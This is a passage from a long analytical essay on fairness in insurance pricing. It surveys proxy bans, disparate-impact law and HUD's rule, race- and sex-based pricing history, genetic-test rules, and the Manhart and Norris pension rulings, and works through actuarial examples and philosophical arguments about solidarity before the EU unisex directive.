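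Bans on proxies prevent insurers from using some other rating factors. Xin and Huang, in *Anti-discrimination Insurance Pricing*, list zip code, credit information, education and occupation as factors that regulators restrict, mainly because of their effect on racial minorities and people with low incomes. At least four US states prohibit or severely restrict the use of education and occupation in car insurance. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts bar insurers from using credit history to set car premiums.

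If a regulator banned mileage as well as group in the example, the insurer would have nothing left to price on. Everyone would pay $450, and independence would hold. Real insurers have many more factors, so a ban on one usually leaves others they can use. Michigan, for instance, bars car insurers from pricing on a customer's postal zone but lets them use larger territories.

A proxy ban can also create a price gap between groups. In one example from Lindholm and colleagues, two factors' links to the protected attribute cancel out, so the price is independent of it. Banning the factor that serves only as a proxy would leave the price correlated with the attribute.

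Limits on unequal outcomes apply to the prices a tariff produces, whatever factors went into it. The European Union, Britain and Australia prohibit indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a disadvantage. American courts developed a similar idea, disparate impact, in employment cases. A strict limit that allowed no justification would come very close to requiring independence. In the mileage example, a $60 cap on the gap between the groups' average prices would still permit prices of $390 and $540.

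In practice these laws let a business justify the disadvantage, and an insurer's usual justification is risk. How close a limit on outcomes comes to requiring demographic parity depends on which risk factors the law accepts. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Insurance Pricing*, explain that comparing two groups' raw prices tests demographic parity, while comparing them after controlling for legitimate rating factors tests conditional demographic parity. They complain that regulators prescribe tests without naming the criterion behind them. Colorado and New York have published the most detailed tests so far. Xin and Huang knew of no legal framework that explicitly assessed indirect discrimination in insurance when they wrote.

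Exceptions for actuarial data are the furthest from independence because they let an insurer discriminate directly, so the whole $180 gap can remain. They are also the closest to group calibration, since the insurer can match each group's premiums to its losses.

### The rules as of late 2026

| Jurisdiction | Attribute | Line | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Race | All | Federal civil rights law and many state laws forbid intentional use |
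| California | Sex | Car | Ban since 2019 |
| California | Marital status | Car | Optional factor since 1996; the commissioner proposed a ban in September 2026 |
| Hawaii, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania | Sex | Car | Ban |
| Most other US states | Sex | Car, life | Insurers may use it if costs differ |
| United States | Race, sex, disability and others | Homeowners | Disparate-impact claims possible; the housing department has proposed deleting its rule on them |
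| United States | Genetic information | Health | Federal ban |
| Florida | Genetic information | Life, disability, long-term care | Ban since 2020 |
| European Union | Sex | All private lines | Ban since December 2012 |
| Great Britain | Race | All | Ban, with no actuarial exception |
| Great Britain | Sex | All private lines | Ban for contracts since December 2012 |
| Great Britain | Age, disability | All | Insurers may use relevant information from a reliable source |
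| Great Britain | Predictive genetic tests | Life | Voluntary code; one test, above £500,000 of cover |
| Ontario | Age, sex, marital status, family status, disability | Car, life, accident, sickness, disability | Insurers may use them on reasonable and bona fide grounds |
| Canada | Genetic tests | All | Insurers may not require a test or its results |
| Australia | Race | All | Ban, with no actuarial exception |
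| Australia | Sex, age, disability | All | Insurers may use them if reliable data make the difference reasonable |
| Australia | Genetic tests | Life | Industry limits since 2019; the government put a bill for a statutory ban to Parliament in 2025 |

The American entries simplify laws that vary by jurisdiction. Xin and Huang cite a survey by Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz that compared the law in 51 jurisdictions as of 2012, across five lines of insurance and nine characteristics. It found that a surprising number of jurisdictions had no insurance law of their own against pricing by race. A federal statute from 1866 fills much of this gap by giving people of all races the same right to make contracts. But it covers only intentional discrimination, so it doesn't prohibit using a neutral factor that happens to raise prices for one racial group.

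### Race and life insurance

The oldest of these bans concerns life insurance. In 1881 Prudential cut benefits on Black customers' policies by a third while charging the same weekly premiums. Other companies adopted similar terms and defended them with mortality statistics, which did show that Black Americans died younger on average.

Massachusetts outlawed race-based pricing of life insurance in 1884, through a bill from Julius Chappelle, a Black legislator. Connecticut, Ohio, New York and New Jersey followed within about ten years. Supporters of these laws didn't need to deny the mortality statistics, because they argued that the figures reflected slavery and poverty, that conditions were changing, and that a healthy Black applicant shouldn't pay for the deaths of other people of the same race.

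The legislators gave up group calibration. An insurer that charged by age alone would now quote the same premium to Black and white customers of the same age, although its own tables predicted different losses. But the laws didn't require insurers to seek Black customers, and many stopped soliciting Black applicants or stopped paying agents commission on sales to them. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at Prudential, published a book arguing that Black Americans were a bad risk by nature, which gave the industry a justification for avoiding them.

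Companies kept selling race-based policies in other states well into the twentieth century. In a 2001 case, Black customers alleged that an insurer had sold them life policies with higher premiums and lower benefits than white customers got. A federal appeals court held that the states' authority over insurance did not block their civil rights claims, as federal judge Pallmeyer (2024) recounts in *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Todman*.

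### Sex and marital status in car insurance

Few people now openly defend pricing by race. Pricing by sex is more contested, since young men have more accidents than young women, and most American states let car insurers charge for the difference. But in 1984 Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld a regulator who had rejected sex-based car rates as "unfairly discriminatory", although the insurer had data showing a difference in cost. The court read the phrase in light of the state's constitutional guarantee of equal rights for the sexes. Montana went further and required unisex prices in every line of insurance from 1985, but its legislature repealed the law in 2021.

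California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to base car premiums mainly on the driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, in that order. The insurance commissioner can approve other optional factors if they are related to the risk of loss. Sex was one of them until January 2019, when the commissioner removed it.

Proposition 103 therefore rules out the flat price that independence would require in the mileage example. California insurers must charge high-mileage drivers more, even if most of them belong to one group. The law also builds in a proxy for age, which isn't an approved factor. A driver with two years' experience is usually young, so pricing on experience brings much of the effect of age into the premium.

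In September 2026 Commissioner Ricardo Lara proposed removing marital status from auto rating as well. According to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026), Lara argued that premiums should depend on how people drive and not on whether they are married. This is a narrower idea of risk than the actuaries'. Insurers could use marital status only if it was related to losses, and the actuarial standards discussed earlier would accept that relationship without proof of a cause. Since marriage rates differ between racial groups, the change might also reduce racial gaps in price, though nobody can tell by how much without looking at each insurer's tariff.

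### Exceptions for actuarial data

The leading Canadian case also concerned a young man's car insurance. Michael Bates, who was unmarried and had a clean driving record, complained that the insurer Zurich charged him more than it would have charged a woman or a married man of his age. Ontario's human rights code forbids discrimination by age, sex and marital status, but lets insurers make such distinctions on "reasonable and bona fide grounds". In 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Zurich by five votes to two.

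The majority held that a discriminatory rate is reasonable if it follows a sound and accepted insurance practice and the insurer has no practical alternative. Statistics alone weren't enough to meet this test. Zurich won because, when it set the premium in 1983, the industry had not collected the data needed to price on other factors. The two dissenting judges thought this rewarded insurers for failing to collect the data. The majority seems to have taken that objection seriously, because it warned the industry that it couldn't rely on the old classifications forever.

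The Canadian exception is stricter than it looks because insurers have to look for an alternative. An insurer that can now measure mileage and braking with a device in the car has less excuse for pricing on sex than Zurich had.

Until December 2012, British insurers could price on sex if data supported it. The EU's unisex rule then ended this exception, and Britain kept the ban after leaving the EU. Under the Equality Act 2010, insurers may still price on disability if they rely on relevant information from a source they can reasonably trust and it is reasonable to act on that information. For age, they need only relevant information from such a source. The Act has no similar exception for race, and a factor that indirectly disadvantages a racial group is lawful only if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

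Australia's federal rules are in four acts, on race, sex, age and disability. Huang and Hooker add that every state and territory also has its own act, which can impose further duties. The federal race act has no exception for insurance, but the other three let insurers discriminate based on actuarial or statistical data if relying on the data is reasonable and the difference in treatment is reasonable given the data. Under the age and disability acts, an insurer that cannot reasonably obtain any data may rely on other relevant factors, which weakens the data requirement for rare conditions.

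Insurers that rely on these exceptions sometimes lose. In 2015 a tribunal in Victoria ruled against QBE, which had refused a travel claim from a student with depression under a blanket exclusion for mental illness. QBE couldn't show that it had based the exclusion on adequate data. That case was about cover, but the same reasoning applies to price, so an insurer has to produce evidence for the distinction it actually made. Huang and Hooker find no formal Australian framework for testing whether a tariff's outcomes are fair, although the human rights commission and the actuaries' professional body published joint guidance on AI in insurance pricing in 2022.

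### Genetic tests

The conflict is unusually sharp for genetic information. Some test results predict early death far better than anything else a life insurer can ask about, but people have no control over their genes. Doctors and patient groups also worry that people will avoid useful tests if the results can raise their premiums. But if insurers cannot use the results, they face adverse selection, because somebody who learns that they carry the mutation for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, has a strong reason to buy a large policy at the standard price.

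American federal law bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums but leaves life insurers free to do so. Florida barred life insurers from setting premiums this way in 2020. Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to require a genetic test, or the results of one, as a condition of a contract. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the act in 2020.

Britain relies on a voluntary code between the government and the insurers' association. Insurers may ask for the result of a predictive genetic test only for Huntington's disease, and only when the life cover exceeds £500,000. This threshold looks like a compromise over adverse selection, since it protects people buying ordinary policies while limiting how much an informed buyer can gain. Australian life insurers have a similar arrangement, with a limit of A$500,000 on death cover.

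The Canadian act and the British code restrict insurers' use of genetic test results but still let them ask about family history. Insurers can therefore charge more to an applicant whose parent died of Huntington's disease, even if the applicant has never taken a test and didn't inherit the gene. The restriction leaves an applicant without the gene worse off unless they can volunteer a favourable test result.

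### Disparate impact and homeowners insurance

The longest American dispute over unequal outcomes in insurance is about home insurance. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing discrimination by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Lenders rarely grant a mortgage on an uninsured house, or, as a federal appeals court put it in 1992, "no insurance, no loan; no loan, no house". The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which administers the act, has long held that the act covers insurers.

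In 2013 HUD issued a rule with a three-step test for disparate impact. The plaintiff must first prove that a practice has a disparate impact on a protected group. The insurer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest. If the insurer does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest.

Suppose houses with worn roofs cost an insurer twice as much as houses with sound ones, and a larger share of group B's houses have worn roofs. A plaintiff could point to B's higher average premium, and the insurer would reply that the roofs explain it. A flat price would probably not count as an alternative, because it gives up pricing on risk. But if the insurer had used the age of the house as a rough guide to the state of the roof, and inspections predicted claims just as well while leaving a smaller gap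 in average premiums, the plaintiff might win.

Insurers said the rule was incompatible with their business, and a trade association, the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America (PCI), sued HUD in 2013. According to Pallmeyer, insurers argued that they classify people by objective risk factors, some of which correlate strongly with race, and that without those factors they would overcharge low-risk customers and drive them away. The industry also argued that the third step was illusory because any alternative factor would measure a different risk.

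The Property Casualty Insurers Association of America (PCI) relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which stops general federal laws from overriding state insurance regulation. Every state permits risk-based pricing, and many require it. PCI argued that federal judges would be doing the state regulators' job if they had to decide whether rates were actuarially sound.

Another association, NAMIC, brought a separate case in Washington, D.C. According to ABA Banking Journal (2023), it argued that its members were "race-blind" and that the rule would force them to collect data on protected characteristics. A race-blind tariff satisfies a ban on using race but can still have a disparate impact, as the mileage example shows, so NAMIC was assuming that the law should require only that ban. In a statement on the case, NAMIC accused the government of turning a system for transferring risk into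 a tool of political policy.

HUD replied that the rule still allowed sound risk-based pricing. An insurer would lose a case only if its practice wasn't based on risk, or if an equally effective practice did less harm. HUD pointed out that insurers had once refused to cover older and cheaper houses, or houses in particular places, on grounds that the loss data didn't support. It also cited price optimization, in which insurers adjust premiums according to how likely customers are to leave, and noted that marketing and claims handling involve no actuarial calculation.

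This seems a good answer to the charge of incompatibility, because the three-step test allows any gap that accurate pricing makes necessary and so falls far short of requiring independence. It is a weaker answer to the question of who should decide, because a court can't tell whether a factor is really based on risk without examining the actuarial evidence, which the insurers said federal judges must not do.

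#### The court rulings

The first ruling, by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2014), went partly to the insurers. PCI had asked for exclusions or safe harbours for homeowners insurance. HUD dismissed the request in half a page, and the court found that it had not given proper reasons. The court sent the question back to HUD but did not strike down the three-step test.

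In 2015 the US Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court limited these claims to "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" and required plaintiffs to show that a particular policy caused the disparity. The case didn't concern insurance, and both sides of the dispute over insurance claimed support from it.

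HUD changed its rule with each administration. In 2020 it issued a narrower rule with a defence for practices that state law made reasonably necessary, but a court in Massachusetts suspended it before it took effect. In 2023 the department restored the 2013 test, with 17 pages on insurance. The court in Washington ruled against NAMIC that September, and Pallmeyer ruled against PCI in March 2024.

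Pallmeyer decided only that HUD had explained itself reasonably, so the ruling is narrower than a victory for disparate-impact claims. The judge found parts of the explanation weak. HUD had argued that insurance markets survived in states with similar liability, but it relied on three court decisions, which Pallmeyer considered too few to support the point. HUD also compared insurers to mortgage lenders without showing that the comparison held. Pallmeyer sided with HUD on the cost of collecting racial data, because the rule doesn't require insurers to collect it and the plaintiff has to produce the initial evidence.

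The ruling also left the conflict with state law to later cases, which have split. In appeals over insurance in Missouri and Texas, state law blocked the federal claim. Courts in Connecticut, California and Washington, D.C. let claims proceed against insurers that gave worse terms to landlords with tenants on housing assistance. In Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, a 1999 precedent restricts federal judges' review of whether coverage limits are actuarially sound.

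HUD said in 2023 that it knew of no disparate-impact claim against an insurer that had gone to trial on the merits. Several had settled. Nationwide agreed in 1997 to revise its rules on the maximum age and minimum value of houses, and Allstate agreed in 2007 to change its credit-scoring formula. Neither company had to equalise average premiums between racial groups.

#### Where the federal rule stands

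PCI appealed. Bott (2025) reported in *7th Circ. Mulls Preemption Of HUD's Disparate-Impact Rule* that, at the January 2025 hearing, one judge found it odd to attack the whole rule in a way that would require surveying all fifty states. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The law firm ArentFox Schiff predicted in *Trump Administration Likely to Shield Property Insurers From 'Disparate Impact' Liability* that a new HUD rule would make the appeal moot.

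In January, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave the subject to the courts. It argued that its rules presumed unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups. That describes the three-step test poorly, because the plaintiff must first prove that a practice caused the difference, and the insurer may then justify the practice. HUD's stronger argument is that courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes after a 2024 Supreme Court decision, so the rules already carried much less weight in court.

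The deletion was still a proposal in August 2026, when HUD (2026) published a further notice extending the effort to its rules for recipients of federal funds. The 2023 text remains in effect until the department issues a final rule, though an administration that opposes it is unlikely to enforce it against insurers. Private plaintiffs can sue whether or not the text is deleted, because *Inclusive Communities* rests on the act itself.

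The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reported in September that fourteen state attorneys general had issued guidance promising to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing. State law may now matter more to insurers than HUD's rule. Courts in Connecticut, California and Ohio have allowed disparate-impact claims against insurers under state law, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act offers no defence against a state's own rules.

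## Equal pension contributions for men and women

Disputes over home insurance mostly concern neutral factors that affect some groups more than others. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), an employer used sex itself to set pension contributions, and both sides accepted its data. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a true statement about women as a group justified charging each woman more.

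### The Los Angeles pension fund

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran its own pension fund, which paid men and women of the same age, salary and length of service the same monthly pension for life. From mortality tables and its own records, the Department concluded that its 2,000 female employees would live a few years longer on average than its 10,000 male employees. The Christian Science Monitor's *Women's greater longevity raises equality issue* gives the difference as five years. Women's pensions would therefore cost more, so the Department made women contribute 14.84% more than comparable men, which left them with less take-home pay than men on the same salary.

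Several women and their union sued in 1973 under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" in pay or working conditions because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Department equalised contributions from January 1975, after California outlawed the higher charge, but the case continued over the earlier payments.

The Department argued that charging women more was fair to men. It couldn't know in advance which women would die early, so unless women as a class paid extra, men as a class would subsidise them. It also argued that the charge was based on longevity, and that the law allowed pay differences based on a factor other than sex.

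Five justices ruled against the Department. Justice Stevens, who wrote for them, accepted that women as a class live longer, but pointed out that many women don't live as long as the average man. Those women had received smaller paychecks because of their sex and would get nothing in return when they retired. Stevens read the word "individual" as ruling out treating people as "simply components of a racial, religious, sexual, or national class", even when the generalisation about the class is true. If a job requires height, for example, an employer can't reject a tall woman because women are too short on average.

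The height example isn't a close match, because an employer can measure an applicant's height but not how long an employee will live. Chief Justice Burger based his dissent, which Justice Rehnquist joined, on this difference. Burger argued that each woman has the same statistical chance of outliving men, so separate tables for men and women treat women as individually as anyone can. Actuaries had used such tables since at least 1843, and sex served as a proxy for all the causes of longer life that a pension fund couldn't measure.

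The majority answered that employers often have to judge people whose future they can't predict, but still may not use race or sex in place of the missing information. White babies born in 1973 had a life expectancy 6.3 years longer than nonwhite babies, but Title VII clearly didn't let an employer adjust take-home pay by race. Burger replied that the exception for factors other than sex applied only to claims of sex discrimination. His reply interprets the statute, but it doesn't explain why an accurate average should make unequal treatment fair for sex and not for race.

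Stevens also questioned why this subsidy in particular should seem unfair. Whenever an insurer groups risks, the better ones subsidise the worse. Healthy employees subsidise medical benefits for the less healthy, and unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones, who tend to live longer. The Department charged men and women the same for death benefits, which are worth less to people who live longer. The size of the pension subsidy was also uncertain, because the plan paid survivors too. Male employees' wives would probably outlive female employees' husbands, so survivor benefits might offset part of the men's subsidy to women.

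### The unequal effect on men

The Department's side also argued that a sex-neutral plan would discriminate against men, who would contribute as much as women but collect for fewer years on average. The Supreme Court rejected this in a footnote. It reasoned that each retiree's total benefits depend on how long that person actually lives, so any difference between men's and women's totals would result from lifespan, a factor other than sex. The majority added that the men's claim would fail even if disparate impact law covered fringe benefits, because any neutral practice affects some groups more than others and courts don't always have to infer discrimination from that.

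The ruling therefore accepts that men as a group get less for their money. It doesn't require independence either. The court compared men and women with the same salary and service, so men could still contribute more on average if they earned more. This is closer to conditional demographic parity, with salary and service accepted as legitimate factors.

The Court held that the charge was unlawful but denied the women a refund. The majority thought that careful administrators could have believed the charge was lawful, and that large retroactive awards might ruin pension funds. Justice Marshall dissented on the refund because nobody had shown that it would threaten this fund.

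### Which quantity should be equal

The conflict is easiest to see in the value of an annuity, a contract that pays a regular sum for life. To find its present actuarial value, an actuary discounts each promised payment to the date of retirement, multiplies it by the probability that the retiree will be alive to receive it, and adds up the results:

value = B × Σ vᵗ × p(t, s), summed over the years t.

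B is the yearly pension, vᵗ is the discount factor for year t, and p(t, s) is the probability that a retiree of sex s is alive in that year. Without interest, the sum is the number of payments the retiree can expect.

Suppose men can expect 20 yearly payments and women 23. A woman's pension then costs 15% more than a man's, which is close to the Department's figure. A pension of $10,000 a year costs $200,000 for a man and $230,000 for a woman. If 10,000 men and 2,000 women pay the whole cost themselves, the average cost is $205,000 per person.

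| Plan | Contribution, men | Contribution, women | Yearly pension, men | Yearly pension, women | Expected payments, men | Expected payments, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions vary by sex | $200,000 | $230,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $230,000 |
| Pensions vary by sex | $200,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $8,696 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Neither varies | $205,000 | $205,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $230,000 |

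In the first two plans, everyone can expect to receive what they paid in. In the third, which has equal contributions and equal pensions, each man expects to lose $5,000 and each woman expects to gain $25,000, a transfer of $50 million in all. As long as women live longer, a plan can match each person's expected payout to what they paid only if the contribution or the pension depends on sex.

Anyone who demands parity must therefore specify what should be equal. The women in *Manhart* wanted to contribute the same amount as men for the same monthly pension, while the Department wanted each dollar contributed to have the same expected value for both sexes. A law review article that the majority cited described an employer as "damned in the discrimination context no matter what he does". If contributions are equal but mortality tables are separate, women complain about smaller pensions, and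 if pensions are equal, men complain that the employer spends more on women.

### Lower benefits in Arizona

Arizona varied the pension rather than the contribution, which Los Angeles had varied (see the second row of the table). This led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983). State employees could save part of their pay and, when they retired, take a lump sum, payments over a fixed period or an annuity from an insurer the state had selected. All these insurers paid a woman a smaller monthly annuity than a man who had saved the same amount. Their tables used age and sex but ignored smoking, drinking, weight and medical history. Nathalie Norris would receive $320 a month for life, and a man with the same investment $354, according to Education Week (1983).

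Arizona argued that the two annuities had roughly the same present actuarial value, because Norris could expect more payments. Five justices rejected this defence. Justice Marshall wrote that Arizona was already assuming that an employer may use sex to predict how long someone will live. If the actuary used one table for both sexes, Norris's annuity would be worth about 10% less than the man's. Comparing the annuities' values therefore cannot settle whether to use sex, because the result depends on whether the actuary has already used it.

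Women made up 681 of the plan's 1,675 members. Under a single table based on that membership, men and women would each have received about $339 a month, if everyone had saved the same amount and taken an annuity. A woman would have gained about $19 a month and a man would have lost about $15. Justice O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, favoured this kind of pooling and said employers didn't have to raise women's benefits to the men's level. Justice Powell, in dissent, cited a Labor Department study of the nationwide cost of equal benefits for future contributions. The estimates were $85 million to $93 million a year with pooling, but $428 million to $676 million if employers had to top up women's benefits, because men's benefits would not fall.

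O'Connor sided with the dissenters on timing, so the ruling applied only to benefits from contributions made after the decision.

Powell had joined the majority in *Manhart* but thought this ruling went too far, since insurers can predict deaths only for groups. He also feared that employers would stop offering annuities, as Arizona had already done after losing in the court of appeals. Actuaries had given a similar warning before *Manhart*. Grubbs (1978), in *The Manhart Case*, summarised a neutral joint brief from the Society of Actuaries and the American Academy of Actuaries. According to the brief, different contribution rates for men and women had largely disappeared, so a narrow ruling would change little. But a sweeping ruling might lead some plans to drop life annuities, because insurers didn't sell unisex ones. Seven members of the society told the justices that the society had not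 properly authorised the brief and that the small group behind it might not represent the range of actuarial opinion.

Marshall noted that by 1982 the University of Minnesota had persuaded two insurers to use sex-neutral tables, whereas Arizona had asked bidders to quote separate rates for men and women. Unisex annuities were therefore possible, but employees could also lose the annuity option altogether, as they did when Arizona withdrew it.

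Both rulings apply only to employers. An employer could still give each retiree an equal sum to spend on the open market, where a woman would usually get a smaller annuity than a man. Burger thought this exception was hard to reconcile with the principle of *Manhart*. The exception makes sense as a limit on an employment law, but neither case therefore settles whether sex-based pricing is unfair in itself.

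### Equity between risks and solvency

The moral case for risk-based pricing starts with actuarial fairness, the idea that a premium is fair when it equals the value of the expected cover. Baumann and Loi trace this idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1963. *Better Together?* (Donahue and Barocas, 2021) describes two further arguments. The first is that people shouldn't have to bear costs caused by other people's actions. The second is that people who don't pay for their own risks may take more of them, a problem known as moral hazard.

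These last two arguments are stronger for driving than for longevity. A higher charge might persuade someone to drive less, but women can't avoid belonging to a group that lives longer, and it would be perverse to want them to die sooner. A defence of the Los Angeles charge therefore has to rest mainly on fair exchange.

The other main argument concerns the insurer's solvency. Like the flat price for drivers, the equal contribution of $205,000 covers the expected payments as long as the mix of men and women stays the same. If women came to make up half of the members, the average cost would rise to $215,000, and the old contribution would leave the fund $10,000 short for each new member. The majority in *Manhart* accepted that a fund may consider the make-up of the whole workforce when it estimates the cost of its benefits.

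Adverse selection is also a threat if men can leave the fund. Some of the Department's supporters predicted it, but the Supreme Court saw no sign of it after contributions became equal in 1975, presumably because a man had to quit his job to leave. The danger was greater in Arizona, where a man could take a lump sum and buy an annuity elsewhere, though he would owe tax on the whole sum in one year. Donahue and Barocas add that adverse selection has generally been less serious in practice than in theory.

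### Baumann and Loi's argument against independence

Baumann and Loi distinguish three kinds of solidarity. Under chance solidarity, people with similar risks share the costs of bad luck, as they do in all insurance. Under risk solidarity, low-risk people subsidise high-risk people. Under income solidarity, the subsidy goes to people with little money. Their argument concerns private insurance that provides only chance solidarity.

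They begin with Aristotle's principle that like cases should be treated alike, and they count people with the same expected claims as like cases. Suppose group A has two low-risk members and one high-risk member, while group B has one low-risk member and two high-risk members. If people with the same risk pay the same price, the groups' average prices can be equal only if low-risk and high-risk people also pay the same. Satisfying both Aristotle's principle and independence therefore requires community rating, a single price for everyone.

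Baumann and Loi argue that a private insurer can't commit to community rating because of adverse selection. The state would have to force low-risk people to buy insurance, which in many cases would be neither justified nor politically feasible. The insurer therefore has to give up either Aristotle's principle or independence. Baumann and Loi give up independence because they find Aristotle's principle more intuitive and better established. They also object that comparing average premiums between groups with different risks doesn't compare like with like.

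Independence and equal prices for equal risks don't always require community rating. Suppose group A is 50% low-risk, 30% medium-risk and 20% high-risk, while group B is 20%, 30% and 50%. An insurer could charge medium risks $600 and everyone else $420. People with the same risk would pay the same, and independence would hold because 30% of each group would pay $600. But this tariff is absurd, because medium risks pay more than high risks. If riskier people may never pay less, a single price is again the only solution here, so the exception barely weakens the argument.

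The premise about private insurance matters more, because members of the Los Angeles fund couldn't leave without changing jobs, so the fund could charge everyone the same. Equal contributions also treated like cases alike, since everyone with the same pension entitlement paid the same. Baumann and Loi's argument therefore gives no reason to oppose the result in *Manhart*. They accept that health insurance may also call for risk solidarity, because society may have a duty to meet people's health needs.

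Defenders of solidarity can also question the argument where insurance is voluntary. If no single insurer can afford to charge equal prices, that may be a reason to regulate all of them together, but it doesn't show that unequal prices are fair. The complaint about comparing unlike groups rests on the assumption that expected cost is the relevant similarity. Stevens treated a man and a woman who had earned the same pension as alike, even though their pensions had different expected costs.

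Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue in *Measuring the right thing* (2025) that people should decide what fairness means in a given context before choosing a statistical measure of it. In insurance, the choice between chance solidarity and risk solidarity determines which measure fits.

### Unchosen risks and past injustice

Many people think it unfair to charge someone for a risk they didn't choose. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) connects this objection to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, which results from gambles people choose to take, and brute luck, which results from things they can't control. An insurer could then charge for option luck, while the community shared the cost of brute luck. Sex falls under brute luck, so a man and a woman with the same pension would contribute equally.

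Other cases are harder to classify. Some people live on a flood plain because they like the view, and others because they can't afford to live anywhere else. Even smoking was once a disputed case. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. If he had been right, smokers would not have chosen much of their extra risk.

Donahue and Barocas point out that actuarial fairness takes no account of whether people are responsible for their risk. Adverse selection seems to force insurers to charge high-risk people more, even when the risk isn't their fault. This argument for risk-based pricing fails wherever the state or an employer can keep low-risk people in the pool. Baumann and Loi concede that low-risk people should sometimes subsidise those who aren't fully responsible for their higher risk, though they don't expect private insurers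 to arrange this.

A related objection is that past injustice can create the differences in risk that insurers then price. Financial institutions in the United States once refused to serve many Black neighbourhoods, and Barry and Charpentier report that this damaged services and infrastructure there. An insurer that later charged those areas according to risk might be accurate, but its customers would be paying for harm that the earlier exclusion had helped cause. Stevens similarly suggested in a footnote in *Manhart* that past employment discrimination might have contributed to the difference in lifespan between men and women.

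Credit scores caused a similar dispute. They predict insurance losses, and insurers told American regulators that people with good scores are more careful. Representatives of the public argued that the scores predicted whether people would file a claim after an accident, not whether they would have an accident. Barry and Charpentier cite research by Barbara Kiviat, who found that policymakers were reluctant to accept that people deserve to pay more because they earn little.

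Someone who favours risk-based pricing can accept that the injustice was real and still doubt that charging groups equal prices is a good remedy. In an experiment by Boonen and colleagues, several pricing models adjusted for fairness between the sexes made younger, lower-risk women subsidise both higher-risk women and lower-risk men. This is good evidence that parity between groups can help the wrong people, but weaker evidence against solidarity in general, since a subsidy could go directly to people with low incomes or unchosen risks.

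Solidarity does not always cost low-risk people money. As Baumann and Loi note, Donahue and Barocas model a high-risk and a low-risk group and find that departing from actuarial fairness can leave everyone better off, because a larger pool costs less per person to run. For this to happen, the savings from size must outweigh the subsidy that low-risk people pay.

### How the fair price depends on the variables

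The fair-exchange argument also assumes that each person has one expected cost for the premium to match, but the estimate of that cost depends on what the insurer knows. Stevens noted that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the difference in lifespan. Suppose that smoking explains the whole difference in the annuity example. Smokers of either sex can expect 18 payments and non-smokers 24. Two-thirds of the men and one-sixth of the women smoke, so the averages are still 20 payments for men and 23 for women.

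| Factor used | Smoking man | Non-smoking man | Smoking woman | Non-smoking woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $205,000 | $205,000 | $205,000 | $205,000 |
| Sex | $200,000 | $200,000 | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| Smoking | $180,000 | $240,000 | $180,000 | $240,000 |

Each tariff charges every class its average cost, but the "fair" price for a woman who smokes is $205,000, $230,000 or $180,000 depending on the tariff, even though her health is the same. Insurers have changed their classes in this way, as they did not use smoking in mortality tables until the 1980s.

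A defender of actuarial fairness could reply that the last price is the right one, because smoking is the better predictor and sex adds nothing to it. That seems correct in this example, but then the sex-based charge was never the fair price. And real insurers can't tell when they have found the last relevant factor. Baumann and Loi call this the reference class problem. An insurer can estimate a person's risk only by treating them as a member of some class, and each person belongs to many classes. They conclude that the choice of classes for judging fairness needs a moral reason from outside the insurer's data. Denuit and colleagues, who adopt Baumann and Loi's criterion for private insurance, agree that different contexts may call for different criteria.

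Barry and Charpentier use a standard formula to show what extra variables do. If Y is the loss and Θ stands for everything that determines a person's risk, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ]).

The insurer bears the first part, the luck that remains once it knows the risk, and policyholders bear the second through differences in their premiums. No insurer ever knows Θ, but each useful variable moves some of the variation from the first part to the second, so more accurate pricing leaves less risk for members to share. In the annuity example, the variance between people's prices is seven times as large when the fund uses smoking as when it uses sex.

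Barry and Charpentier observe that, as insurers have gained access to more personal data, people have come to see individual pricing as fairer than pooling. Stevens used the principle in *Manhart* to defend a shared contribution, but a fund could also follow it by ignoring sex and basing each member's contribution on measured habits and health. In the smoking example, such a fund would again collect 15% more from women on average.

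## Unisex premiums in the European Union

The American pension rulings bind only employers, whereas the European Union's Directive 2004/113/EC, a law on the equal treatment of men and women as customers, covers private insurance but not insurance that comes with a job. Since 21 December 2012, EU insurers have had to charge a man and a woman who differ only in sex the same price for the same new policy. The directive originally allowed exceptions, but the Court of Justice of the European Union removed them in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), known as Test-Achats after the Belgian consumer organisation that brought the case.

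### Article 5 and its exception

Article 5(1) of the directive barred insurers from charging individuals different premiums or paying them different benefits because of their sex, in contracts concluded after 21 December 2007. But Article 5(2) let governments opt out by permitting "proportionate differences" where sex was a determining factor in the risk and relevant, accurate data supported the difference. A government that did so had to publish the data, keep them up to date and review its decision after five years.

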